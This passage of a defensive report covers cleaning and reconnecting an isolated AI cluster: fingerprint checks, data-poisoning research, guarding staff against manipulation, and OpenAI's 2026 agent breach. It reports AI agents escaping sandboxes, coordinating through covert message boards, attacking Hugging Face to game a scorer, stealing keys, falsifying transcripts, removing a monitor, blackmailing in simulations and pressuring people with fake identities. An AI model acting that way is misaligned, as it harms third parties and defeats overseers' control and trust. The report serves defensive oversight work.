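- **Unchanged.** The file has the same fingerprint as in the baseline, so its contents are the same.
- **Changed.** The name is on the list but the fingerprint differs. Staff can restore the file from an independent copy if they have one.
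- **New.** The file is not on the list. Staff should set it aside until they know what created it and whether anyone needs it.
- **Missing.** The list includes a file that storage no longer holds. Somebody may have deleted it in the normal course of work, or the AI may have removed evidence.

Most changes on a working cluster are routine, because programs constantly update databases, logs and temporary files. Faulty hardware can also alter data. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a faulty processor or AI chip gives a wrong result without warning, and say that defective chips often escape factory tests. A changed file is a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself show that an AI tampered with anything.

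An unchanged file can also be harmful. If ordinary training produced the misaligned AI, its weights may match the baseline exactly. Staff can use the fingerprint to check whether the model is the one the developers saved, but not whether it is safe to run.

### Checkpoints made after the baseline

Suppose Sunday's list of fingerprints includes checkpoint 40 of a training run, and the run saved checkpoints 41 to 46 before Friday. None of these six checkpoints will match an earlier fingerprint, because training alters the weights at every step. The comparison correctly marks them as new but cannot distinguish changes made by normal training from interference.

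A fingerprint taken on Tuesday would show whether anyone had altered checkpoint 42 since then, but not whether the AI had changed the training data or the weights on Monday. Staff also cannot read the weights as they would read a program, since a checkpoint may contain hundreds of billions of numbers with no labels explaining what they do.

Staff could test how the model behaves, but a hidden behaviour might appear only in response to a particular phrase or situation. They could also repeat the week's training from checkpoint 40 on clean machines with verified data. This would take as much computing as the first attempt. The new weights might also differ from the old ones just because parallel chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently, so a mismatch would be weak evidence of tampering.

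The practical choice is to go back to checkpoint 40 and lose the training done since Sunday. The owner may want to keep checkpoint 46 for investigators, but should not train new models from it. If the suspicion is about the model being trained, checkpoint 40 may have the same problem, and developers have to go back further or investigate that model separately.

### How few documents can plant a hidden behaviour

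Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples so that a model learns something its developers did not intend. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular trigger.

Researchers used to discuss poisoning in terms of the percentage of training data an attacker controlled, which implied that larger models should be harder to poison because they train on more data. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this idea in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025).

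The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of training data per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. These documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers trained each combination of model size, data amount and number of poisoned documents three times, for a total of 72 models.

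The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, which made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents. The researchers counted an attack as a success if the trigger made a model's text more unpredictable by over 50 on their scale. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training.

The team then resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of examples) two finished chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In both cases, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In the Llama experiments, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference,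 and the model still behaved normally without the trigger.

The study has important limits. Its largest model trained from scratch had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the 100 billion assumed for the illustrative cluster. It tested only simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues do not know whether more complex ones, such as an agent acting maliciously in certain situations, would need more examples. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the German backdoor.

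They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into a safe assistant. Earlier research was inconclusive. One study they cite found that a gibberish backdoor survived those stages, but it did not scale the training data with the size of the model. Another found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but it did not plant them during the first stage.

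Souly and colleagues were mainly concerned with outsiders who put text on the public web and hope that a developer collects it. An AI with write access to a cluster's storage could add text there directly. The study means that staff cannot dismiss a few hundred unexplained documents as too few to matter. It does not show that such an AI could pass its aims to a future model, which would be much harder than making the model write gibberish.

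Reading documents at random is unlikely to uncover the poisoned ones. If a training set has a billion documents and 250 are poisoned, a team that reads 100,000 at random has about a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing one. Comparing fingerprints would identify every document added or altered since the baseline, whatever its contents. Staff should therefore restore large training sets from the baseline. Fine-tuning sets are often small enough for people to read the new examples, although readers may not recognise a trigger that looks like ordinary text.

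### How long an inspection takes

Guo and Tomlinson write that the kind of storage AI data centres use can hold exabytes, each of which is a thousand petabytes. Suppose an operator wants to compare 100 petabytes with the baseline and can read 1 terabyte a second:

100 petabytes = 100,000 terabytes

100,000 terabytes ÷ 1 terabyte per second = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

At a tenth of that speed, the same job takes more than 11 days. The speed depends on how many clean machines staff have. If each machine can read and fingerprint 10 gigabytes a second, staff would need 100 to reach 1 terabyte a second. Moving the drives out of suspect storage servers adds work. If each drive holds 20 terabytes, there are 5,000 to move, which would take 20 technicians over eight hours at two minutes per drive.

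After 28 hours of reading, staff have a sorted list of files but still have to judge what the changes mean. Suppose the store holds a billion files and one per cent of them, or 10 million, are changed or new. Even if software can explain 99.9 per cent of those from trustworthy records, people still have to examine 10,000. At five minutes each, this would take ten people more than two working weeks.

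Staff can avoid most of this work by deciding which files they need before they start reading. If the owner can resume with 1 petabyte of software, models and data, checking a clean copy takes 17 minutes at the same speed. The remaining 99 petabytes can stay on disconnected drives until somebody needs a file from them.

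## Protecting on-site staff from manipulation

An AI that cannot reach the internet directly might still reach it through the people inspecting the cluster, who are in the building for days. They can plug the outside cable back in, which no program on the machines can do. They may also carry phones, which have their own connection to the outside, and they move drives between the cluster and clean machines.

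Good security is designed to push an AI towards manipulating people. Gruetzemacher builds on a framework by Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND, which would force even a superintelligent AI to rely on methods with a significant chance of failure or detection, such as persuasion. Cutting the network has a similar effect, so the operator has to make sure that attempts to manipulate staff fail and that someone notices them.

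### How an isolated AI could reach the staff

Staff act all day on information from machines. If the AI controls one of those machines, it can choose what the machine shows them.

| Channel | What staff normally do with it | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Consoles and chat windows | Type commands and read the replies | Compare the replies with outside meters and records |
| Work tickets | Replace or reconnect whatever the ticket names | Telephone the person who issued it |
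| Status displays | Decide which machine needs attention | Read a separate instrument, since displays can be false, as at Natanz |
| Building alarms and door controls | Leave a room or open a door | Inspect the area, and find out beforehand whether the alarm shares a network with the cluster |
| Email and internal chat | Follow requests from colleagues | Telephone the colleague |

Channels that run off site, as email often does, stop working when the network is cut.

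An AI could use such channels to persuade, deceive, threaten or make offers. Persuasion tries to change a person's judgement. For example, a technician might read that hospitals depend on the service and come to believe that the isolation should end. Deception can work even on a technician with sound judgement, because it gives them false information. If a ticket describes an outside link as a faulty internal cable, a conscientious technician may repair it, and a rule against arguing with the AI would not prevent this. A threat might involve private information from stored messages, and an offer might be money or help with a sick relative.

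### Persuasion in text conversations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They talked to either a person or an AI, and the researchers did not tell them which. The comparison was a neutral chat about another subject.

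The human persuaders had strong incentives, and some groups prepared extensively. The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, compared with about 13 for the AI. The table gives the AI's lead over each group.

| Persuader | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
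| 132 ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | 4.2 |

The last row helps explain the others. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per message and began replying in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across all groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants seemed largely unable to tell them apart.

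In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers by less than 7 pence.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to protect an operator, because a persuaded staff member could plug in a network cable within a minute.

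### False identities in a UK government test

In July 2026 an AI agent put pressure on a real person who had a professional duty to refuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

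In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the maintainers, who decide which changes the project accepts, then invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When a user publicly identified the malware, the agent rewrote its code history and claimed the malicious part was an accident. The Record reports that it also arranged more fake endorsements, timed to look like independent feedback. The maintainer refused the code.

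AISI found no real-world harm, but it says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. It cannot tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and in some runs a faulty prompt had made the task look impossible to complete by legitimate means. One refusal is also weak evidence of how often such pressure would work.

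An agent on an isolated cluster could not open accounts on public websites, but it might create accounts in the ticket system or use a real colleague's name. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised security changes and falsely named a colleague as the approver. Staff should therefore give no weight to supporting messages, however many there are, until they have spoken to the supposed senders.

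### Threats and the search for a human helper

The best-known evidence on threats comes from simulations in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), which gave 16 models access to a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that day and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and rates for the other models ranged from zero to 96 per cent. Anthropic had written the scenario to make blackmail look like the only way for the model to protect its goals, so the rates do not predict behaviour in ordinary work.

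Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. But in the technical account of the same title, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. They warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5, which had no training on those scenarios. According to Lynch and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test.

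In a real case of coercion, an agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, to make him reverse his decision to reject its code.

Another of their simulations more closely resembles an isolated cluster. Claude Opus 4.5 played an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic and found evidence that the company was publishing a misleading safety result. Managers told it to drop the matter. It tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It could read an outside discussion channel but not post there. The model then identified a hesitant junior researcher as a remaining way to get the information out. It gave her the evidence, kept her informed of new developments and helped her word a post to look like an innocent technical question, which she then posted.

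The model's concern was legitimate in the story, and the model repeatedly warned her of the risk to her career. Another AI played all the human characters, so the simulation does not show whether a real employee would have agreed. It shows a model turning to a person after its own outside channels had closed. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable way to count how often this happened, but they did count how often models sent confidential material out themselves. This was rare. Opus 4.7 did it in three of 20 runs, and none of the other 12 models did it more than once.

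### The AI-box role-plays

Long before these experiments, people used role-play to try to settle whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement. In the AI-box game, one person plays the AI and another plays a gatekeeper who can release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, played the AI in the first two games in 2002 and agreed to pay the gatekeeper $10 in one and $20 in the other if he failed. The players agreed in advance only to secrecy and a minimum of two hours. *AI-Box Experiment*, a web page about the game, lists five tests, of which the AI player won three.

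The transcripts of these informal trials are unpublished, so nobody else can examine what persuaded the gatekeepers. The trials were also narrow. According to *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the official rules forbid real bribes and threats, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper makes it knowingly. If a technician reconnected a cable because of a false ticket, that would not count as a loss in the game.

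### Do these findings apply to trained staff?

Technicians at an isolated cluster should be harder to persuade than the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Those participants had volunteered online, had no orders to hold their position and risked nothing by changing their minds. Technicians know the system is under suspicion and can consult one another. Shifting someone's opinion of a policy by 13 points is also much easier than getting them to break a rule and risk losing their job.

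But an AI on the cluster might have days instead of 14 minutes, and it might have read the staff's stored messages. It also needs only one person to give in. If each of 20 staff independently has a one per cent chance of giving in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. The one per cent is an assumption, because no experiment has measured the rate for trained staff guarding a suspect AI.

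Orders help most against persuasion, because a technician told to leave the outside cables alone can ignore any argument for reconnecting them, however good. The same discipline can make deception easier, because someone who reliably follows work orders will also follow a false one. For well-trained staff, false information is probably a greater danger than clever arguments, so the procedures should not rely on a technician recognising a trick as it happens.

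### Procedures on site

Nobody has tested the following procedures on an isolated AI cluster, but each blocks a way of manipulating staff that some evidence suggests may be a risk.

Staff should not hold an open conversation with the system, because conversation lets the AI make many claims quickly, learn what worries people and adjust its approach. Technicians who must use a console should type commands from a printed sheet and ignore any text addressed to them. Limiting the length and speed of replies would help less than banning conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, an AI with these limits lost only about 30 per cent of its persuasive effect and was still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

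Every physical change should need two people, even replacing one cable. If the 20 staff in the example work as ten pairs, and both members of a pair would have to be manipulated independently, the chance that at least one pair fails is about 0.1 per cent. If both members trust whatever is written on the same ticket, the chance is nearly 10 per cent. The second person should therefore receive the order separately and check the cable against a printed plan. However, one authorised person can cut the power alone.

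Staff should confirm any order they see on a screen by telephone before acting on it. The line must be independent of the site, since many office telephones use the same data network as the computers. Staff should make the call themselves, using a number from a printed card, and read the order back. A familiar voice on an incoming call is weak evidence of who is calling, because software can imitate voices.

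Shifts should be short, perhaps four hours, because tired people make more mistakes and long exposure gives an AI more chances to influence them. Three pairs could cover the whole day, each working four hours and resting for eight. Shorter shifts mean more handovers, where important details can get lost. The outgoing pair should hand over a paper log in person rather than leave notes on the cluster.

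Guards should search people for phones, drives and other devices on the way in and out. A phone could reconnect the cluster without anyone touching the main cable, and someone could use a drive to remove data, including a model. Staff still need to move evidence and clean copies of software, so each approved drive should have a number, and two people should sign for it at the door.

If a fire alarm sounds, everyone should leave without waiting for a phone call, because the fire may be real. But nobody should restore an outside link because of any alarm. If there is a safe switch on the way out, the last person out can use it to cut power to the chips.

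Decision-makers, including anyone who may approve reconnection, should never read the system's output. They should work away from the site and rely on reports and independent measurements.

### Reading the output without giving it influence

Investigators will learn little about what the system was doing unless someone reads what it wrote. The readers can work in another building from copies of the frozen jobs' transcripts, without access to the cluster or authority over its cables and power. The AI cannot respond to a reader's doubts through a copied transcript, although it may have written the text expecting someone to read it.

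Under this arrangement, the people who read the AI's arguments cannot act on them and instead report to decision-makers who have not seen them. But the AI can still influence the decision-makers through a reader's report, much as the simulated researcher posted a message that the model had helped to write. If a reader believes a false claim and reports it as fact, the decision-makers may believe it too.

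The format of the report can reduce this risk. Readers should answer fixed questions, such as which accounts a job used, and mark whether each answer comes only from the cluster or also from an independent record. They should not recommend what to do. Two readers can work on the same transcript separately, so that the decision-makers see where they disagree. The report also needs a few lines for unexpected findings, because nobody can think of every question in advance. Those lines give the AI a small chance to influence the report, but without them the investigation might miss something important.

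Another AI could read the output instead, but it might not report honestly. Lynch and colleagues gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the model had complied. When the prompt said that a "non-compliant" label would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview chose the wrong label 85.6 per cent of the time. A stricter definition reduced this to 6.7 per cent, but the model then usually gave no valid label, mostly because it refused to. With the original definition, GPT-5.5 was wrong 11.1 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1 per cent. The researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so these results are not a fair ranking of the models.

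An operator who uses an AI reader should choose one from a different developer than the suspect model, ask it narrow factual questions and have people check a sample of its answers. The reader should also have no tools for taking action, because in the AISI incident an agent tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might read and follow them.

### Early signs that the protections are failing

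Manipulation may first show in how people behave or in the paperwork. Supervisors should watch for several signs:

- a member of staff argues for an exception to a rule they accepted the day before;
- nobody can trace a work order, or the person named on it denies issuing it;
- several messages support the same request, but none of the senders can be reached by telephone;
- a report from the site repeats arguments or phrases from the system's output;
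- someone wants to be alone with a console, or keeps staying after their shift;
- a request has a deadline too short for a confirming call.

People also argue for exceptions because they are tired or because a rule is bad. A supervisor who notices a change in someone's behaviour should move that person to other work without blame and check the facts independently. An untraceable work order is more serious, because something may be issuing orders through the management software. Staff should stop any work based on it, then cut the power to the chips unless a telephone call quickly turns up an ordinary mistake.

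Staff must also be able to report threats safely. Blackmail works only while the victim wants to keep something secret, so the operator should promise in advance that nobody will lose their job over a private matter that comes out because of a threat. Staff who think the isolation itself is wrong should have the phone number of a named person off site who has not read the system's output and has the authority to investigate.

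## OpenAI's restart of a compromised test environment in July 2026

The nearest real case to cleaning and restarting an isolated AI cluster happened at OpenAI in early July 2026. The company cleaned a test environment that its own agents had broken into and put it back into use, and within hours agents were on the internet again. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI had to clean up a second time.

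On 26 August 2026, OpenAI released a technical report on the incident, and three outside investigators released METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, almost all from 7 July or later. They did not examine how OpenAI responded, so OpenAI's own account is the only evidence on the clean-ups.

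The agents ran their code in sandboxes, virtual computers that OpenAI had set up to isolate them from the internet and usually from one another. Software enforced this isolation, and the agents could still reach a shared service that supplied software packages and had an outside connection. Physically disconnecting a cluster from outside networks would remove the connection that these agents eventually used, but agents could still leave each other messages on shared services inside the building.

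### Messages between agents, April to June

OpenAI found that its agents first wrote a file to the package service on 20 April. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in the service asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. From the next day, other agents came across such notes and began leaving their own. Their ordinary login let them write to the service, so they did not have to break into it.

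By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the messages. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the package service and created two administrator accounts for themselves.

The next day a monitoring tool alerted staff to a scan of the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which agents must exploit a given software flaw. They also saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Agents kept using the service heavily for another week, until it crashed late on 4 July.

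### The first clean-up and the restart

On 5 July, responders investigated the crash and found an account, storage areas and command-running plug-ins that nobody had authorised. They concluded that agents had controlled the service as administrators. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

A rebuilt service went online early on 6 July. OpenAI had blocked the flaw that gave the agents administrator rights and stopped giving new jobs the shared login. Later that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the service failed, but they tested only the routes they used.

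Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. According to METR, researchers launched several large ExploitGym experiments with at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached an outside website through the rebuilt service. This was about three hours after the first of the runs METR studied began, and less than two days after the service came back.

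OpenAI had restarted the same kind of test that led to the crash, and at full scale. A closely watched trial with a few hundred agents might have exposed the problem at much lower cost. But such a trial could also have missed the problem, since most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined the message board.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On the afternoon of 8 July, agents found a new way to exchange messages, and late that evening one of them created what became the main message board. Within three hours of the first message there, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

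These counts from METR are estimates. There was far too much text for three people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on that model, and the rest ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis but cannot rule it out.

The board let a project outlast the agent that began it. The agent that created the board soon passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newer agent then sent out hundreds of assignments. Other agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own test results but would give the group useful information.

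On 10 July an agent posted working credentials for Hugging Face users' accounts. From 11 to 13 July agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to one of its clusters and downloaded four private code repositories, before Hugging Face locked the agents out.

At about 01:30 on 12 July many of the agents stopped at once, and activity on the board dropped. The eleven agents METR identified as the attack's main coordinators had all stopped by early that morning. METR does not know why, but thinks something outside the agents' control probably ended their runs. This unplanned stop suggests that ending jobs can quickly break up a group of agents, but every agent's job has to be ended. On the morning of 13 July some of the remaining agents stole the package service's signing key, the secret it uses to mark login passes as genuine.

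The agents were trying to get a good score on a test, and many had a task with no known solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. METR concludes that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI puts more weight on their search for ready-made solutions. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version had no such check. Many agents could already have submitted a correct answer, so the attack gained them nothing.

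OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work, to measure the models' full abilities. The incident is therefore good evidence of what many agents can do together when they have impossible tasks and an overlooked way to communicate. It is weaker evidence of how an AI with hostile long-term aims would behave, since such an AI would probably leave fewer messages for investigators to read. But these agents did a lot of damage without hostile aims, and many joined the attack after reasoning that it was outside their assigned task.

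The agents also tampered with records. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries about what an agent had done, all of them small tests. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that no such attempt it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. METR adds that the agents' preparations for the falsification were still visible in the transcripts, though a more careful agent might not have left them there.

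### What the first clean-up missed

The responders fixed the flaw they had found, but the service had others. Agents that OpenAI wanted to keep apart also still shared the service, which had an outside connection.

The leaders of the response did not know about the message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rebuild cleared the board only as a side effect. Yet a team had seen an agent use it in late May, and staff had seen it again while investigating the alert of 27 June. Together, these observations would have given the leaders reason to ask how agents could communicate and whether it was safe to run the same agents again. Instead, they treated the incident as a break-in through a software flaw, and the normal remedy for that is to repair the flaw.

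An operator can reduce this risk by having someone reread old alerts before a restart, including those that staff dismissed, and ask every team that worked with the suspect model whether team members noticed anything odd.

The first clean-up also left the model itself unchanged. OpenAI had been training several research models in May and June, and the one that later led the attack had trained while agents had a message board and unintended internet access. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. Cheating sometimes earned a high score, as when an agent obtained and copied a piece of software that it was supposed to recreate without seeing the original.

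OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that had helped to produce the model and found that agents had probed the systems around them more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this experience probably made it easier for the agents to come up with the July message board. Rebuilding the service erased the old messages but could not remove anything the model had learned from them.

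This explanation is plausible but unproven. OpenAI reports no comparison with a copy of the model that trained without a message board, and METR did not investigate the training. Even without practice, an agent stuck on an impossible task might think of leaving a note, as one evidently did in May.

If the explanation is right, an operator may have to go back further than the first known administrator access on 26 June, which preceded the 4 July crash, to find a safe copy. Agents had been exchanging messages since 12 May, and the first unexpected file dates from 20 April. A checkpoint from mid-June could therefore match its fingerprint and still contain what the model had learned from five weeks of misuse.

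### Leftover keys on 19 July

On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage, including the stolen signing key and code for making login passes with it. The new agents used the key and code to regain administrator access. They did not need a hidden program on the machine because they could make a new pass at any time.

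Agents stole the key a week after OpenAI had rebuilt the service, so it was not left over from before the first clean-up. It then sat in storage for six days. Still, the episode shows why staff have to replace the key as well as delete an intruder's accounts, since an intruder with a working key can make new ones. On an isolated cluster, files left by a suspect AI could help any other model that staff later run there, including one they bring in to help investigate.

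The agents then gained full administrator control of a research cluster that supported the virtual machines in which agents worked. They also set up services in OpenAI's cloud account that may have opened part of the company's internal systems to traffic from the internet. OpenAI does not report that the agents reached the weights of the models they ran on.

A monitoring alert arrived at 12:03 UTC that day, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a central store, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

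On 9 July, earlier agents had also replaced a trusted software image in the package service with one of their own. If OpenAI had created or restarted a machine that used the trusted image, the machine could have fetched the replacement and run the agents' code. OpenAI found no sign that this happened.

### The second clean-up

In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Later that day, OpenAI connected the activity to the Hugging Face attack. The response that followed went much further than the one two weeks earlier.

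| Target | What OpenAI did on 5–7 July | What OpenAI did from 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | Paused some, then resumed them on 7 July | Stopped all ExploitGym runs and blocked new ones |
| Package service | Rebuilt it and blocked the known flaw | Removed it from the agents' environment |
| Outside connections | Restricted some kinds of request | At first denied the agents' jobs all outside access |
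| Servers | Reported no wider rebuild | Wiped and reinstalled those known to be compromised, and began rebuilding the whole cluster |
| Model | Kept using it | Stopped its training and use, and locked up its weights |

By 23 July staff had reported that all jobs using the research model's family were shut down and that the weights were locked away. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July staff found another checkpoint from the same family that was still available and shut it down. Few people or programs had been using it, which may be why nobody had noticed it. Operators should search for running copies themselves, because a list compiled from teams' reports can miss one.

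OpenAI kept the weights. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies it could find elsewhere and began changing the encryption keys. This keeps the model available for later study, although METR's investigators could not question it and had to work from transcripts.

The technical report says OpenAI had started rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage, but gives no completion date. OpenAI also does not mention checking firmware, even though agents had taken full control of at least one server. That may be because it ran the cluster on a cloud service, whose provider would normally be responsible for the firmware. An operator that owns its machines would have to do those checks itself.

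### Restarts since August

OpenAI wrote on 18 August that after the second clean-up it approved jobs one at a time, and that some needed changes first. The company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It prioritized moving safety and alignment research to the secured systems. Many jobs for Astra, its next model, were still waiting.

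OpenAI also extended its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. This monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers. OpenAI says the extended monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, but it reached that conclusion after the attack, when it knew what to look for.

On 28 August OpenAI restarted its largest training run, which it had held back until the new security requirements were in place. It kept some smaller experimental runs on hold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). By then it had built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra did not try in any. This was a large improvement on the behaviour behind the July attack, but it did not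 extend to every kind of oversight, as an Astra agent removed its own monitor during a coding job in October.

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model in training reached an outside chatbot, and the automatic stop failed. It is not clear whether the model belonged to that run. OpenAI's monitoring had improved greatly since July, when agents had internet access for more than eleven days before an alert exposed them. In September the alert came within minutes, but the model still ran for hours.

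*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that on 25 September OpenAI announced another halt to its frontier training, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. The company said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

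Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the agents that OpenAI had set to attack its barriers broke out of virtual machines, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be separate. A similar exercise before 7 July might have revealed that the rebuilt package service could still carry messages.

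On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Agents could have used one weakness to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told both organisations that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but neither has verified the repairs.

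## Deciding whether and how to reconnect

After staff have inspected and cleaned an isolated cluster, someone has to decide whether to reconnect it. Suspicion alone justified cutting the links, because staff could easily undo the cut. Reconnecting may be impossible to undo, since a copy of the AI that reaches an outside computer will stay there after staff disconnect the cluster again, so the decision to reconnect needs its own evidence. Before the July restart, OpenAI's responders had repaired the flaw they knew about, but agents were on the internet again within hours.

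The cluster has also changed since the cut. The AI may have used its remaining hours of computing to make changes, and staff have restarted servers, rewritten firmware and moved disks, any of which can introduce faults. After a month offline, a cluster also lacks a month of security fixes, so it may be easy to attack when it reconnects, even if nobody has tampered with it.

The pressure to restore service grows every day, whether or not the evidence improves. The operator can relieve some of it by moving the most important customers to another site or an older model. Gruetzemacher argues that people should judge a recovery by more than its speed.

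A month of good behaviour while the network is cut is poor evidence that the AI is safe. If a hostile AI waiting for the links to return would behave as well as a harmless one, an operator who put the chance of hostility at 30 per cent before that month should still put it at 30 per cent afterwards.

### Four choices

| Choice | What goes back online | What the owner gives up | Main remaining danger |
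|---|---|---|---|
| Never reconnect | Nothing | The service, and the use of the machines if they stay off | Somebody later reconnects or sells the machines |
| Recover selected data only | Chosen files, on other machines | The hardware, and every file nobody chose | A chosen file contains a hidden change |
| Rebuild from the trusted baseline, then reconnect | Clean software with older data and models | Work done since the baseline, and the time the rebuild takes | Firmware that nobody could check, or a baseline that already includes the AI's changes |
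| Reconnect in stages, with limits and a ready cut-off | A small part of the cluster at first | Full service for some weeks | Tampering that has no effect until the last stage |

Never reconnecting makes sense if the possible loss is enormous or the owner has no trusted baseline. The owner should then turn the machines off, since a suspect AI would otherwise have years to work. The owner will also be tempted to sell such expensive hardware. A buyer could reconnect it without any of the evidence, so the owner should scrap any part whose firmware nobody can verify or rewrite.

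Recovering only selected data suits an owner who needs research results or customer records more than the machines themselves. Staff should carry the files out on numbered drives or send them over a one-way link, and open them on clean computers that have no other connections. Simple formats are safer because opening a file such as a table of measurements is unlikely to run a program, although the numbers may be false. Software and model weights can do harm as soon as somebody uses them.

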